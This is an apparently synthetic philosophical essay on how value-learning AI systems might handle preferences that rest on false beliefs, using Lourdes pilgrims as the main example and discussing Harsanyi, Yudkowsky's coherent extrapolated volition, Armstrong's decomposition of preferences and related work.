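# What AI systems that learn human values should do with preferences that rest on false beliefs

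## How a preference can depend on a belief

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their words, choices or feedback, instead of pursuing a fixed goal written by a programmer. What people want depends a good deal on what they believe, and some of their beliefs are false. So a system that learns from people will also learn preferences that those people would drop or change if they knew better, with religious practice as the largest case.

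Suppose a woman with a chronic illness asks an AI assistant to plan and pay for a trip to Lourdes, in the French Pyrenees. In 1858 Bernadette Soubirous reported visions of the Virgin Mary there, and said that Mary had told her to drink from a spring and wash in it. The woman wants to bathe in the water because she thinks it may well cure her. She also enjoys the company and the singing. The assistant thinks the water will probably do nothing for her illness. It can book the trip, discuss its doubts with her first, or look for another way to give her what she wants. Each choice assumes something about what she really wants.

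Customers like her would be common. *The Lourdes Pilgrimage and the Impact on Pilgrim Quality of Life* (Klimiuk and Moriarty, 2021) reports that four to six million people visit Lourdes each year, many of them ill. According to the Lourdes Sanctuary's *Miraculous healings*, the Catholic Church has recognised 72 of more than 7,000 reported cures as miraculous, and 50 of those 72 followed contact with the water.

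### Learning, extrapolating and combining

Inverse reinforcement learning is one standard technique of value learning. A system observes what a person does, assumes that they act fairly effectively to get what they want, and infers what they want from their actions. Developers tune chatbots similarly, by training them on people's judgements of which answer is better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) discusses both methods together, then considers the complication that the person may still be finding out what they like, as when a recommendation system starts observing someone who is new to films.

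An action reflects both what a person wants and what they believe. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a man called Ben who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. The action alone does not show which, though a system with earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies could guess that he misread it. Beliefs can also affect ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes a study in which priming changed both what people believed about an AI agent's abilities and the preferences they gave as training feedback. Beliefs about a machine's abilities are very different from religious beliefs, such as belief in heaven, but the result still means that nobody can simply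 treat preference data as a record of values alone.

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. This is easy in Ben's case, because he would want the tuna, and few people would say that handing it to him overrides his wishes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several things that an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their well-being. For Ben, these mostly agree once someone has read him the label. They may conflict for the woman bound for Lourdes, because her instruction is to book the trip, her informed preference may be to stay at home, and her well-being could favour either. Gabriel also points out that a system can only get to informed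 preferences by applying a corrective filter to the ones it observes, and somebody has to decide what goes into that filter.

Aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one choice, which a system has to do when it acts for a family, a town or all of humanity. The most ambitious proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), combines aggregation with extrapolation. Under CEV, a very powerful AI would act on the extrapolated wishes that humanity would share.

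### Four relations between wanting and believing

A belief-dependent preference is one a person holds at least partly because of something they believe about the world. A preference can depend on a belief in quite different ways, and Lourdes has examples of them all.

The sick woman wants to bathe as a means to a cure, so her wish depends on the belief that bathing will cure her. If she lost that belief, she would no longer want to bathe, but she would still want to be well. Ben's mistake is of this sort, and so are most everyday mistakes. These are the easy cases, because an AI system can still serve the further want.

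A preference can also depend on a belief because its object is something the person believes exists, as when someone wants to praise a god. For *Transcendent Experiences Among Pilgrims to Lourdes* (2021), Rahtz, Warber and colleagues interviewed 67 pilgrims, several of whom spoke of being close to Mary or to God. One 59-year-old woman felt nearer to Mary at the grotto, especially when a crowd was singing hymns. She wants to be near Mary, and if there is no Mary to be near, no other plan will achieve that. An assistant could perhaps give her the feeling of nearness, but that is different from being near Mary, and she might well turn it down.

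A preference can also depend on belief in an authority. A person may want to do whatever a god commands, so their specific preferences depend on what they think the god has commanded. An 84-year-old convert told Rahtz and colleagues that he had asked Mary what she wanted him to do and had heard a voice inviting him to Lourdes. One such belief can support many preferences, about food, sex, money and the working week. Someone who loses the belief may lose all of these preferences, or may find that they have come to care about some of them anyway. Even a believer who is right about the god can be wrong about what it commands.

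Some practices may not depend on a belief. At Lourdes, a "water gesture" has replaced the full bath since the COVID-19 pandemic. A volunteer pours the water, and the pilgrim washes hands and face with it. Mitchell, in *The Water of Lourdes*, reports that pilgrims understand the gesture as "more symbolic than substantive". If that is right, the gesture's meaning, like that of a melody or a vow, does not lie in stating something true or false (it is non-truth-valued), so an AI system would have no belief to correct. How much of religion works like this depends partly on what religious statements mean, which philosophers dispute.

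One person can have all of these reasons at once, and any of them can lead to very similar behaviour. Mitchell met a woman from Birmingham who keeps Lourdes water by her front door and dabs a little on her temples before going out, which reassures her on days when her social anxiety is bad. She may think that the water protects her, or that Mary does, or it may be a habit that steadies her, and a system could not tell which just by watching her.

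Hope of a cure may not be the most common reason for going to Lourdes, though it is the first an outsider would think of. Klimiuk and Moriarty surveyed self-described sick pilgrims from an English diocese, 93 before the trip and 71 just after it, and asked those who had returned which aspects had done most for their quality of life. Forty put the spiritual and religious aspects first, and nobody put physical healing first or second. This is weak evidence about motives, because the survey did not ask why people had gone, and a pilgrim who hoped for a cure and came home ill had no healing to rank. Rahtz and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Dutch pilgrims that asked more directly. Praying for one's own healing came last of twenty items, though a pilgrim in good health has little healing to pray for. Together, the surveys suggest that an assistant would misread many visitors to Lourdes if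 it assumed that they had all come for a cure. The other visitors' preferences may still depend on beliefs, since "spiritual and religious aspects" probably covers a good deal of dependence through an object.

### What the trip is worth

Dependence as a means is simple enough to put into numbers. The expected value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability that the person gives each outcome times what that outcome is worth to them:

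expected value = Σ (believed probability of outcome × worth of outcome)

Say that the sick woman values a cure at 100 and gives it a probability of 0.3 if she goes (and zero if she stays at home). She values the company and the singing at 10, and the trip costs her 15 in money and effort. If she goes and the cure comes, she ends up with 100 + 10 − 15 = 95. If it does not come, she ends up with 10 − 15 = −5. The trip as she sees it is worth

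0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × (−5) = 25

and she should go. If the true probability of a cure is 0, only the second outcome is left and the trip is worth −5.

A second pilgrim has the same hopes and costs but values the company at 20. Given his belief, the trip is worth 0.3 × 105 + 0.7 × 5 = 35 to him, and after correction it is still worth 20 − 15 = 5. Both pilgrims hold the same false belief and give an assistant the same instruction, but correcting the belief reverses only the first pilgrim's decision. If they can only travel together, and if it makes sense to add their values, the joint trip is worth 60 under their false belief and 0 after correction.

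De Font-Reaulx gives a similar but more general formula. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of each other thing it affects, calculated using the person's own probabilities. For the woman, the trip's intrinsic value is −5, and the hope of a cure adds 30, which is the only part that depends on her false belief.

It matters how wrong she is. Her trip breaks even at a probability of 0.05, so an assistant that thinks her far too hopeful, but still puts the chance at one in ten, would not disagree with her decision. Her 0.3 could also be mistaken even if Catholicism is true, and a priest who believes in all 72 miracles could tell her that it is much too high. Rahtz and colleagues put the number of officially sick or disabled pilgrims at 80,000 a year, and people have reported fewer than a tenth as many cures in all the years since 1858.

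The sums are also correct only if the company and the singing keep their value once the belief has gone, which is doubtful. If the singing is praise, part of its value depends on there being someone to praise. The second pilgrim has only 5 to spare, so if more than a quarter of his 20 depends on the belief, the value of his trip falls below zero too. A system cannot simply look up how much depends on it, because he may never have asked himself what hymns would be worth to him if nobody heard them.

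### How many people this concerns

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates, from more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers, that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020. The other 24.2%, about 1.9 billion people, did not. Pew's newest projections, in *The Future of World Religions* by Diamant and colleagues (2026), show the unaffiliated falling to 17% of the world's population by 2070, while Muslims rise from 26% to 36% and Christians stay at about 29%. Much of the projected change is demographic. Business Today's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa* reports from the same study that the number of unaffiliated people is projected to fall because China's population is shrinking, but to rise in 141 other countries and territories.

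These figures count people by religious identity. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), someone who calls himself a Christian counts as one whatever he believes or practises, and a person with no religion may hold religious beliefs and attend services. So 75.8% is not the share of people whose preferences depend on a religious belief, but it does show that a project of learning human values cannot treat religion as a minor matter. Gabriel leaves religious beliefs out of his list of moral outlooks that an AI system might adopt, but notes that much of humanity would turn to them first.

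### If the belief is false

The question is what a system should do with a preference if the belief it rests on is false, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether any religion is true. Believers face the same question about one another. A Muslim who holds that Jesus was a prophet and not God must think that Christian worship of Jesus involves a mistake, while a Christian must think that the Muslim has missed something very important. Fewer than three in ten people identify with even the largest religion, so whichever religion is right, if any is, most people identify with a different one or with none.

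The problem also arises outside religion. A man buys a herbal extract every month for his painful knees, but the extract does nothing. He wants it as a means to relieve the pain, so he would presumably like to know that it doesn't work. A woman wants to spend a large sum on restoring a violin because she believes her great-grandfather carried it through a war. While looking for a restorer, the assistant finds a receipt showing that her uncle bought the violin second-hand in 1962. Her preference depends on the false belief through its object, since she wants to restore her great-grandfather's violin. But this violin has been in the house since before she was born, and she learned to play on it. It is much less clear what she would want after reading the receipt, or whether the assistant should show it to her before the work begins.

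De Font-Reaulx ends on a case like these, a smoker who would not smoke if he knew what it does to his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him to smoke. There are four main answers to the general question:

- Correct the belief first, and serve the preferences that the person would have afterwards.
- Split the preference into parts and keep those that survive the correction, such as the company and the singing.
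- Honour the preference as it stands, because it is the person's own.
- Let believers revise their own beliefs, in their own time and by their own standards, and have the system follow where they go.

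## The case for correcting the belief first

The first answer is that a system should treat every belief-dependent preference like Ben's choice of the wrong tin. It should work out the person's informed preference and act on that instead. Economists and moral philosophers developed this view long before anyone needed it for AI, to explain when giving people what they ask for helps them.

### Manifest and true preferences

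In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi defends a utilitarianism that measures the good of society by its members' preferences. He starts from "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. But he thinks it absurd that we should have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. So he separates the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour, which may come from factual mistakes, careless logic or strong emotion, from their true preferences. These are the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He counts only true preferences towards the good of society, and excludes even some of those, such as sadistic and envious ones.

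In his later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which would do almost nothing for the type he has, when medicine A is the best treatment. Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A, so we can say that A is better for him without appealing to anyone's values but his own. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls this link between a person's good and her own motivations undeniably attractive, even if she would have those motivations only in some idealised situation. The sick woman bound for Lourdes is like Ron. Her manifest preference is to go, but if the water can't cure her, her true preference is to stay at home.

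An argument of Harsanyi's also applies to the pilgrim who wants to be near Mary, though her case looks harder. He says that people want real money, success, love and respect, and would not settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. The pilgrim presumably wants Mary herself to hear her. If nobody is listening, an assistant that helps her go on praying isn't giving her what she wants, and on this view it would take her faith more seriously by correcting her belief than by indulging it.

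Harsanyi lets a person's informed preferences decide how much weight to give comfort drawn from a mistake. He expects the person, once informed, to give it less weight than other comfort, though he allows that special conditions could make a mistake desirable. Informed people can also differ. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Harsanyi would equally accept the considered decision of a patient who took them.

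Two philosophers refined the test. Richard Brandt proposed cognitive psychotherapy, the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy, 1999), and held that a desire that cannot survive this process is irrational. Peter Railton added an adviser, a fully rational and informed version of the person. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes his account as holding that something is good for a person if this adviser would want the actual person to desire it, whether or not the adviser desires it too. Someone who knows a town well doesn't need a map, but would want a version of themselves who was lost to have one. Likewise, a woman who had learned that nobody hears her prayers might have no wish to pray, but still want her believing self to keep going to the church where she has all her friends.

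### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies the same idea to an AI far more powerful than any human adviser. In his first example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could open both boxes, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, let him choose badly so that he is more careful next time, or advise him to ask for B.

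Yudkowsky argues that giving Fred box A would not really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have chosen B if he had known the diamond was there. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for A.

These reasons all apply to Fred, but some can fail to apply to religious beliefs. People feel disappointment or regret only if they discover the mistake, as Fred would by opening the box. The sick woman will find out whether she is cured, but a woman who prays to Mary all her life may die without discovering that nobody was there. Predicted regret then can't justify correcting her, so the case has to rest on what she wanted and what she would have chosen. A helper also can't avoid the problem by making her belief true, as it could for Fred by moving the diamond.

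Yudkowsky then describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong or become hard to trust, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace:

- Spread is unpredictability. There may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, for instance.
- Muddle is inconsistency. You would not want the banana if you got it, and would complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance result. A medium-distance one would take a long education before it seemed obvious, and a long-distance one would make no sense to you at all.

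Ben's tuna is at short distance. The Lourdes trip is too, but only if the woman would change her plans after seeing the record of cures. For most devout people, the conclusion that their god does not exist would be at medium distance or beyond.

With these ideas in place, Yudkowsky lists the conditions under which CEV would consult humanity's wishes:

- We "knew more". Fred knows which box has the diamond.
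- We "thought faster". Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks takes another week, and sees an easier way.
- We "were more the people we wished we were". The extrapolation includes people's wishes to change their own characters.
- We "had grown up farther together". It models people influencing one another, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
- Our wishes converge and cohere. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the system leaves options open, and where their wishes conflict it has less to act on, which is a matter of combining people.
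- The wishes are "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and "interpreted as we wish that interpreted". People's own wishes decide which of their desires count, and can even replace the procedure.

Yudkowsky wants the system to be more cautious about promoting an outcome than about preventing one. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, the system should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might reasonably stop people from destroying it. Later in the text he makes these rules about influence optional for the starting procedure. He keeps the rule that a young AI faced with too much spread and muddle must not guess, and should instead leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

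### What becomes of faith

Fred reappears in two passages that bear on religion. In one, he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong in this sort of case. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky cautiously calls Fred's volition on the question muddled, rather than saying that Fred really wants box B and that his refusal can be ignored. This verdict does not apply to the many believers who will happily discuss what they would want if they were wrong, or to anyone who would calmly accept an empty box.

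In the other passage, Fred wants to murder Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, which the people of his islands believe is possible. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. With less hatred in him, he would be horrified at what he had planned. So Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, as a medium-distance judgement. Fred's religious ideal survives the loss of the belief that came with it, and overrides his desire to kill Steve. (Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed separating the parts of a preference deliberately.) But Yudkowsky stipulates that the wish survives. A different Fred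 might stop caring about his hatred once he learned that he could never become a celestial being.

In the longest passage on faith, Yudkowsky responds to people who had asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He imagines brilliant programmers who have al-Qaeda's usual morals and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they cannot see. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. "Study the Qur'an and implement it" would not work, because he would never do it. They need advice that would rescue someone from fundamental errors, whatever those errors were, and the way to persuade him to take it is to follow it themselves.

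Yudkowsky imagines a group of Muslims advising him. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate, that is, to rely on a version of himself who knew more and thought faster. They would have him include everyone in the world in the extrapolation, since they could not get him to include only Muslims. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, this would worry them, so they would ask him to extrapolate to a medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam.

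This is why believers can accept the procedure beforehand without doubting anything. Someone who is sure that her religion is true should expect people who know more to agree with her. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about any scripture. If the Pnakotic Manuscripts, fictional texts from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, really are the source of all goodness, the extrapolation will show it.

Suppose a Muslim, a Christian and an atheist each give a probability of 0.9 that a better-informed humanity would come round to their own view. At most one of them can be right, so the three probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 2.7, and most of the three will be disappointed. Yudkowsky recognises this and considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. If the al-Qaeda programmers needed such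 a judge, he would advise them to add safeguards so that they did not find out that everyone would end up an atheist. He writes that he wants them "to think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle."

That remark raises a difficulty for the whole approach. The programmers' willingness to extrapolate itself depends on a belief, since they expect Islam to win. If they learned only that it would lose, they would presumably withdraw their consent, but if they were fully informed and had become atheists, they would presumably give it. Saying that they truly consent means choosing the fully informed version of them, which assumes the very procedure they were asked to consent to. Yudkowsky's best reply is that he is in the same position. He does not know what the extrapolation would find either, and says he would be under no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him.

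A religious believer who wants whatever God commands may reject this approach from the start, on the grounds that human wishes, however well informed, are the wrong place to look for guidance. Yudkowsky answers that if a chain of moral reasoning would convince any open-minded human, the extrapolation will follow it. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that human reason is corrupt and only revelation can correct it.

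### A friend who has heard the argument

Yudkowsky argues that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky recognises exceptions, such as parents and children.

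Yudkowsky does not extend the limit to genies. A genie might explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, be told to stop answering back, and then grant the wish, killing him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. He concludes that genies require different precautions because they are not human.

The assistant booking the trip to Lourdes is in a position much closer to the friend's. The worst likely outcome is a wasted journey, the woman can change her mind until she leaves, and the assistant knows what she thinks and feels only from a few messages. By Yudkowsky's own standard, it should tell her what it knows about the cures and, if she still wants to go, book the trip. If she meant to stop a treatment that was keeping her alive, the assistant's position would be closer to the genie's.

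CEV would not correct anyone's beliefs in this way. Yudkowsky thinks the system would harm humanity by arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning, since people should work out their own philosophies. So "correct the belief first" can mean two things. An assistant can tell someone the facts and do what she then asks, or a system can calculate what she would ask for if she knew the facts and act on that without telling her. The arguments from Ron and Fred support both approaches, but only the first lets her challenge what the AI takes to be the facts.

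### Accuracy that does not depend on preference

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want factual accuracy to be independent of preference. They argue that people say they want accurate AI but reward answers that fit what they already think. A system that learns from those rewards will repeat and reinforce its users' misconceptions. They say that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false is an improvement, but that this still makes accuracy depend on preference, when accuracy should be "answerable to reality". They would test accuracy with forecasting scores and measures of whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right.

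Their proposal is a constrained optimisation problem. The system tries to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful even when breaking those limits would produce a better result. This rules out benevolent deception. Even if hope did the sick woman good, an assistant could not tell her that the water works, though it could choose its emphasis and timing as an honest doctor would.

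Kazeev and Phan criticise CEV for being "volitional all the way down", since even its final test is what humanity would want. If an idealised humanity wanted some comforting falsehoods, an AI following CEV would supply them, whereas their own system would refuse. They also respond to the charge that accuracy and honesty are really Western values. They concede that any defence of these values comes from some tradition, but argue that accuracy, unlike views about gender roles, can be checked against something outside preference.

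A religious believer could accept that accuracy is answerable to reality as readily as the al-Qaeda programmers accepted extrapolation, since she thinks her beliefs are true. But this standard is hard to apply to much of religion. Kazeev and Phan count religious holidays among the surface conventions that an AI should adapt to, and the rejection of biological evolution among failures of accuracy. Much of religion falls between these. A forecasting score can show that an assistant is right about how many sick pilgrims will recover, but no such test can show whether Mary hears their prayers. For claims of that kind, somebody has to decide how confident the system should be before it can correct anyone, and the standard provides no method for deciding.

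### Can anyone be fully informed?

Critics of informed-preference theories doubt that the idea of a fully informed version of a person makes sense. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), points out that comparing lives properly seems to require knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no one can know this about all of them at once. For example, part of living an Amish life is not having tried the alternatives, so a version of the person who had tried them would not know what that life is like for someone who hadn't.

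The reply is that Harsanyi's definition requires only the relevant information, and most corrections need very little of it. Ron needs one medical fact. The sick woman needs to know how few cures people have reported, which she can learn without living any other life. But this reply works best when people prefer something because they believe it will get them something else they want. Someone deciding between a life with God and a life without God does seem to need to know what both are like, and Sobel thinks no single adviser can make that comparison.

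Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asks why the adviser should have any authority. So much information could change a person's character and concerns until the adviser was effectively someone else, and something is not good for me just because a very knowledgeable stranger wants it for me. Railton's version helps a little, because his adviser considers what to want for the actual person. Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps more. It lets a system act readily on conclusions the person would soon accept, and treat with suspicion those that only a very different version of the person would reach. But the system then has little authority to correct a person's deepest beliefs.

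L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that both teach us something we could not have known beforehand and change what we care about. Having a child is one of her examples, and losing or gaining a faith is plausibly another such experience. A devout man cannot know what it would be like to stop believing, and once he had stopped, he would judge the change by his new values. Many people are glad they left a religion, as are many who converted to one. If a system predicted that he would be glad either way, the prediction would give it no reason to push him in one direction rather than the other.

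A defender can answer that the man can ask people like him who have been through it, and that a system could gather far more of this testimony than he could. The testimony is useful evidence about whether he would be lonely or relieved, but it cannot settle whether to judge the result by his present values or his later ones. A better defense is that the man should stop believing because the belief is false, whether or not he would be glad. This position is coherent, and Harsanyi comes near it when he makes it a duty to accept unpleasant truths rather than live in a fool's paradise. But he presents this as each person's duty to be honest with himself, and adds that tact and respect for people's feelings may limit what we tell others.

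### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. We usually care about good conditions for judging because they help us get something right. We trust a colour judgement made in daylight over one made in a dark room because we can see the thing's colour better in daylight. But the theories Enoch has in mind hold that nothing is valuable apart from people's responses to it. Better conditions then have no independent value to reveal, so the usual reason for preferring them doesn't support favouring informed desires. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise to avoid the embarrassing results of relying on actual desires.

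There is a good reply when the false belief is about means. Ron wants the medicine that will make him better, so his own desire already favours A, and telling him which bottle it is in imposes no outside standard. The same is true of any desire that aims at the real thing, as Harsanyi thinks most of our important desires do. This justifies correcting the beliefs that a person's aims depend on, but not making the person calmer, cleverer or more consistent, because Ron's desire for the right medicine does not obviously include a desire to have a different mind.

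CEV is supposed to cover these further changes too, since it extrapolates people only as they wish. Yudkowsky has the system answer "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it works out what Fred's volition is. But a believer could use this clause to protect her faith. She might let a machine correct her about medicines and train times, but not want it to work out what she would care about if she no longer believed in God. If people's own wishes justify the idealisation, it is hard to see what would justify overriding this wish. A defender could say that she too would want the correction if she were better informed, but that assumes her informed wishes already have the authority that Enoch is questioning.

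### Where correction would stop

Many secular readers will like the first answer because they expect it to change other people's minds. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give them a reason to worry that it would change theirs too. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, many of our values are unjustified in the same way, because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth.

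Full information includes the history of our values, so correcting factual beliefs can change values that never seemed to depend on facts. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief if she reflected on all the facts, including how the belief evolved. On a theory that ties moral facts to such reflection, evidence about the belief's evolution is evidence against it. Philosophers have made debunking arguments against retribution, egoism and the preference for our own species. Dale and Saad suggest that an AI that had learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

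They mention religion only in passing, but their argument clearly applies to it. A system could discount a man's religious values because he would have different ones if he had been born elsewhere, and the same is true of many people's belief in equality or personal freedom. A humanist who welcomes correction because she expects it to remove superstition and leave her own values alone is taking the same risk as the al-Qaeda programmers.

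The best reply is to distinguish showing that a belief is false from showing that someone has no good reason to hold it. The record of cures at Lourdes is evidence that the water seldom if ever heals. A debunking argument offers no such evidence about whether suffering matters or whether we owe our families anything. A system could correct only beliefs that the evidence counts against. This would protect friendship and equality from the pill argument. It would also protect a good deal of religion, including any belief in God for which the system had only an account of its origin.

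Dale and Saad reach a similarly cautious position by thinking about risk. They argue that responding wrongly to debunking arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. So an AI should err towards changing its values too little, and people should be able to correct its mistakes later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. As a toy test, three copies of GPT-4 with different moral theories would read fabricated evidence that evolution explains why we think early death is bad, and then vote on a hypothetical choice to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rule is unanimity, one vote against would block the killing. Under the same rule, a parliament that included a Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist outlook could agree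 to tell Ron about his medicine, but would seldom agree to treat anyone's religion as a mistake.

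## The case for keeping the parts that survive correction

Under the second answer, the system also corrects the false belief, but first it splits the preference into simpler ones, a step called decomposition, so that it can keep those that don't depend on the belief. If an assistant only corrects the sick woman's belief about the water, she stays at home and gets nothing. If it has also noticed that she likes company and singing, it might find her a choir nearby. Suppose the choir gives her the same pleasure, which she values at 10, for 3 in money and effort. The choir is then worth 7 to her, more than either staying at home or making a trip that can't cure her.

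This approach requires less of a system than full extrapolation does, because the system doesn't have to predict what the woman would want if she were completely informed. She can also read the list of parts and say if it's wrong.

### Singing God's praise

Stuart Armstrong applies the method to a harder case, a believer who longs to praise God in heaven. He writes as an atheist, and suggests that religious readers think of another religion's god, one they believe doesn't exist.

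Armstrong assumes that people compare possibilities using partial models, which contain the few things they are thinking about (foreground variables) and take everything else for granted (background variables). The believer may have just one foreground variable, "praise God in heaven". Armstrong breaks it up by following what she associates with it, and suggests that she might care about humility, holiness, the ecstatic feeling of praise, and gratitude.

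Armstrong finds nothing wrong with the humility or the ecstatic feeling, so he keeps both. Gratitude is a problem because there is no God to be grateful to. If she feels it only towards God, he erases it as an error. But if she feels grateful in general towards parents, mentors and anyone else who made her who she is, then her gratitude to God is a special case of a good preference, applied to someone who doesn't exist. He splits holiness further because it is too vague to keep or drop as it stands. It may cover rituals, a sense of transcendence and spiritual experiences, and she may care about some of these much more than others.

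Armstrong also finds that she tacitly assumes she would still be herself. He thinks no living human could enjoy praising anyone for more than a few hours, so she presumably expects God's presence to change her desires. But then her sense of humour, her favourite films, her sexual preferences and most of her other quirks would stop mattering or be overwritten. She hasn't noticed that she is imagining such a different person, which Armstrong considers the main error in her preference.

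Overlooking the change is a strange choice for the main error, because it has nothing to do with whether God exists. She would be overlooking it even if heaven were real. Many believers also avoid this error. Paul tells the Corinthians that "we shall all be changed", and plenty of Christians look forward to that.

Armstrong himself longs for a world in which people spontaneously help one another with their problems, and he thinks this wish is wrong in a similar way. It too assumes that people would stay much as they are, though this is a smaller mistake here because people cooperate far more often than they sing praises for days on end. The larger mistake is to assume that spontaneous help would work as efficiently as markets and other arrangements that rely on self-interest. Once he notices that assumption, he weighs the lost efficiency against the wish. He still mildly has the wish, and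 concludes that it is no longer wrong, though nobody else has to share it. By the same standard, a believer who knows that heaven would transform her and wants to go anyway isn't making the main error Armstrong identifies.

### When the parts add up to less than the whole

Armstrong warns that a word like "holiness" can make people feel far more warmly about the whole than about any of its parts. He would mostly trust their feelings about the parts. He makes an exception for experience, because a believer may greatly enjoy feeling that something is holy, even if she cares less about what holiness would involve in the outside world.

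Suppose our believer values praising God in heaven at 100. When asked to value the parts separately, she gives humility 10, the ecstatic feeling 25, holiness 20 and gratitude 15, for a total of 70. If her gratitude is only for God, 55 is left as the residual value of the preference, which is what it is still worth to her without the false belief. Armstrong's warning suggests that the 30-point gap between 100 and 70 was a halo, and that she is better off without it. But the 30 could also be the value she places on God being there, which was never on the list. People also value friendship more than the sum of conversation, favours and lunches, and we don't usually call that a mistake.

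A system could try to tell the two apart by having her go through the parts slowly while she still holds the false belief. If her valuation of the whole drops towards 70, the extra was probably a halo. If it stays at 100 and would drop only if she stopped believing, the list of parts is missing something. Her residual value is 55 either way, but in the second case she has lost something she really wanted.

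### Gratitude to nobody

Armstrong erases gratitude that is only for God by giving it a value of zero. Whether zero is correct depends on what happens to a desire whose object doesn't exist. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person and one proposition: the desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) describes an alternative by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, who add a second proposition, the condition under which the desire applies. If that condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled, as a bet is when the race never takes place. Santa's non-existence therefore doesn't frustrate a child's desire for him to have a nice Christmas. An obvious way to score desires is to give satisfied ones positive value, frustrated ones negative value and cancelled ones zero.

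*Desires with Presuppositions* also suggests testing whether going without the desired thing is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. Someone who wants tea with sugar and finds no sugar in the house wanted both the tea and the sugar, so the desire is frustrated.

Suppose a man recovers from an illness and wants to thank God for it. If nobody healed him, he probably won't mind that nobody got thanked. His desire is cancelled, and Armstrong's zero is right. But the pilgrim who feels close to Mary at the grotto wants Mary to be there, and would mind Mary's absence. Her desire was frustrated even before anyone told her, so zero understates how badly things have gone for her. Gratitude can also involve a desire like hers. Some people want to thank God because they want their lives to have been a gift, and if nobody gave them their lives, that desire is frustrated too.

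Not everyone accepts the third category. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that many desires that seem conditional are unconditional ones that people haven't thought through. A boy who wants to be a fireman just wants to be one, and assumes he will still want to when he grows up. On her reading, the recovered man just wants to thank God and has never considered that there might be no God. *Theorizing about Desire* prefers the conditional account because it explains why the boy is no worse off as an adult for not being a fireman, and the same reasoning would apply to the recovered man.

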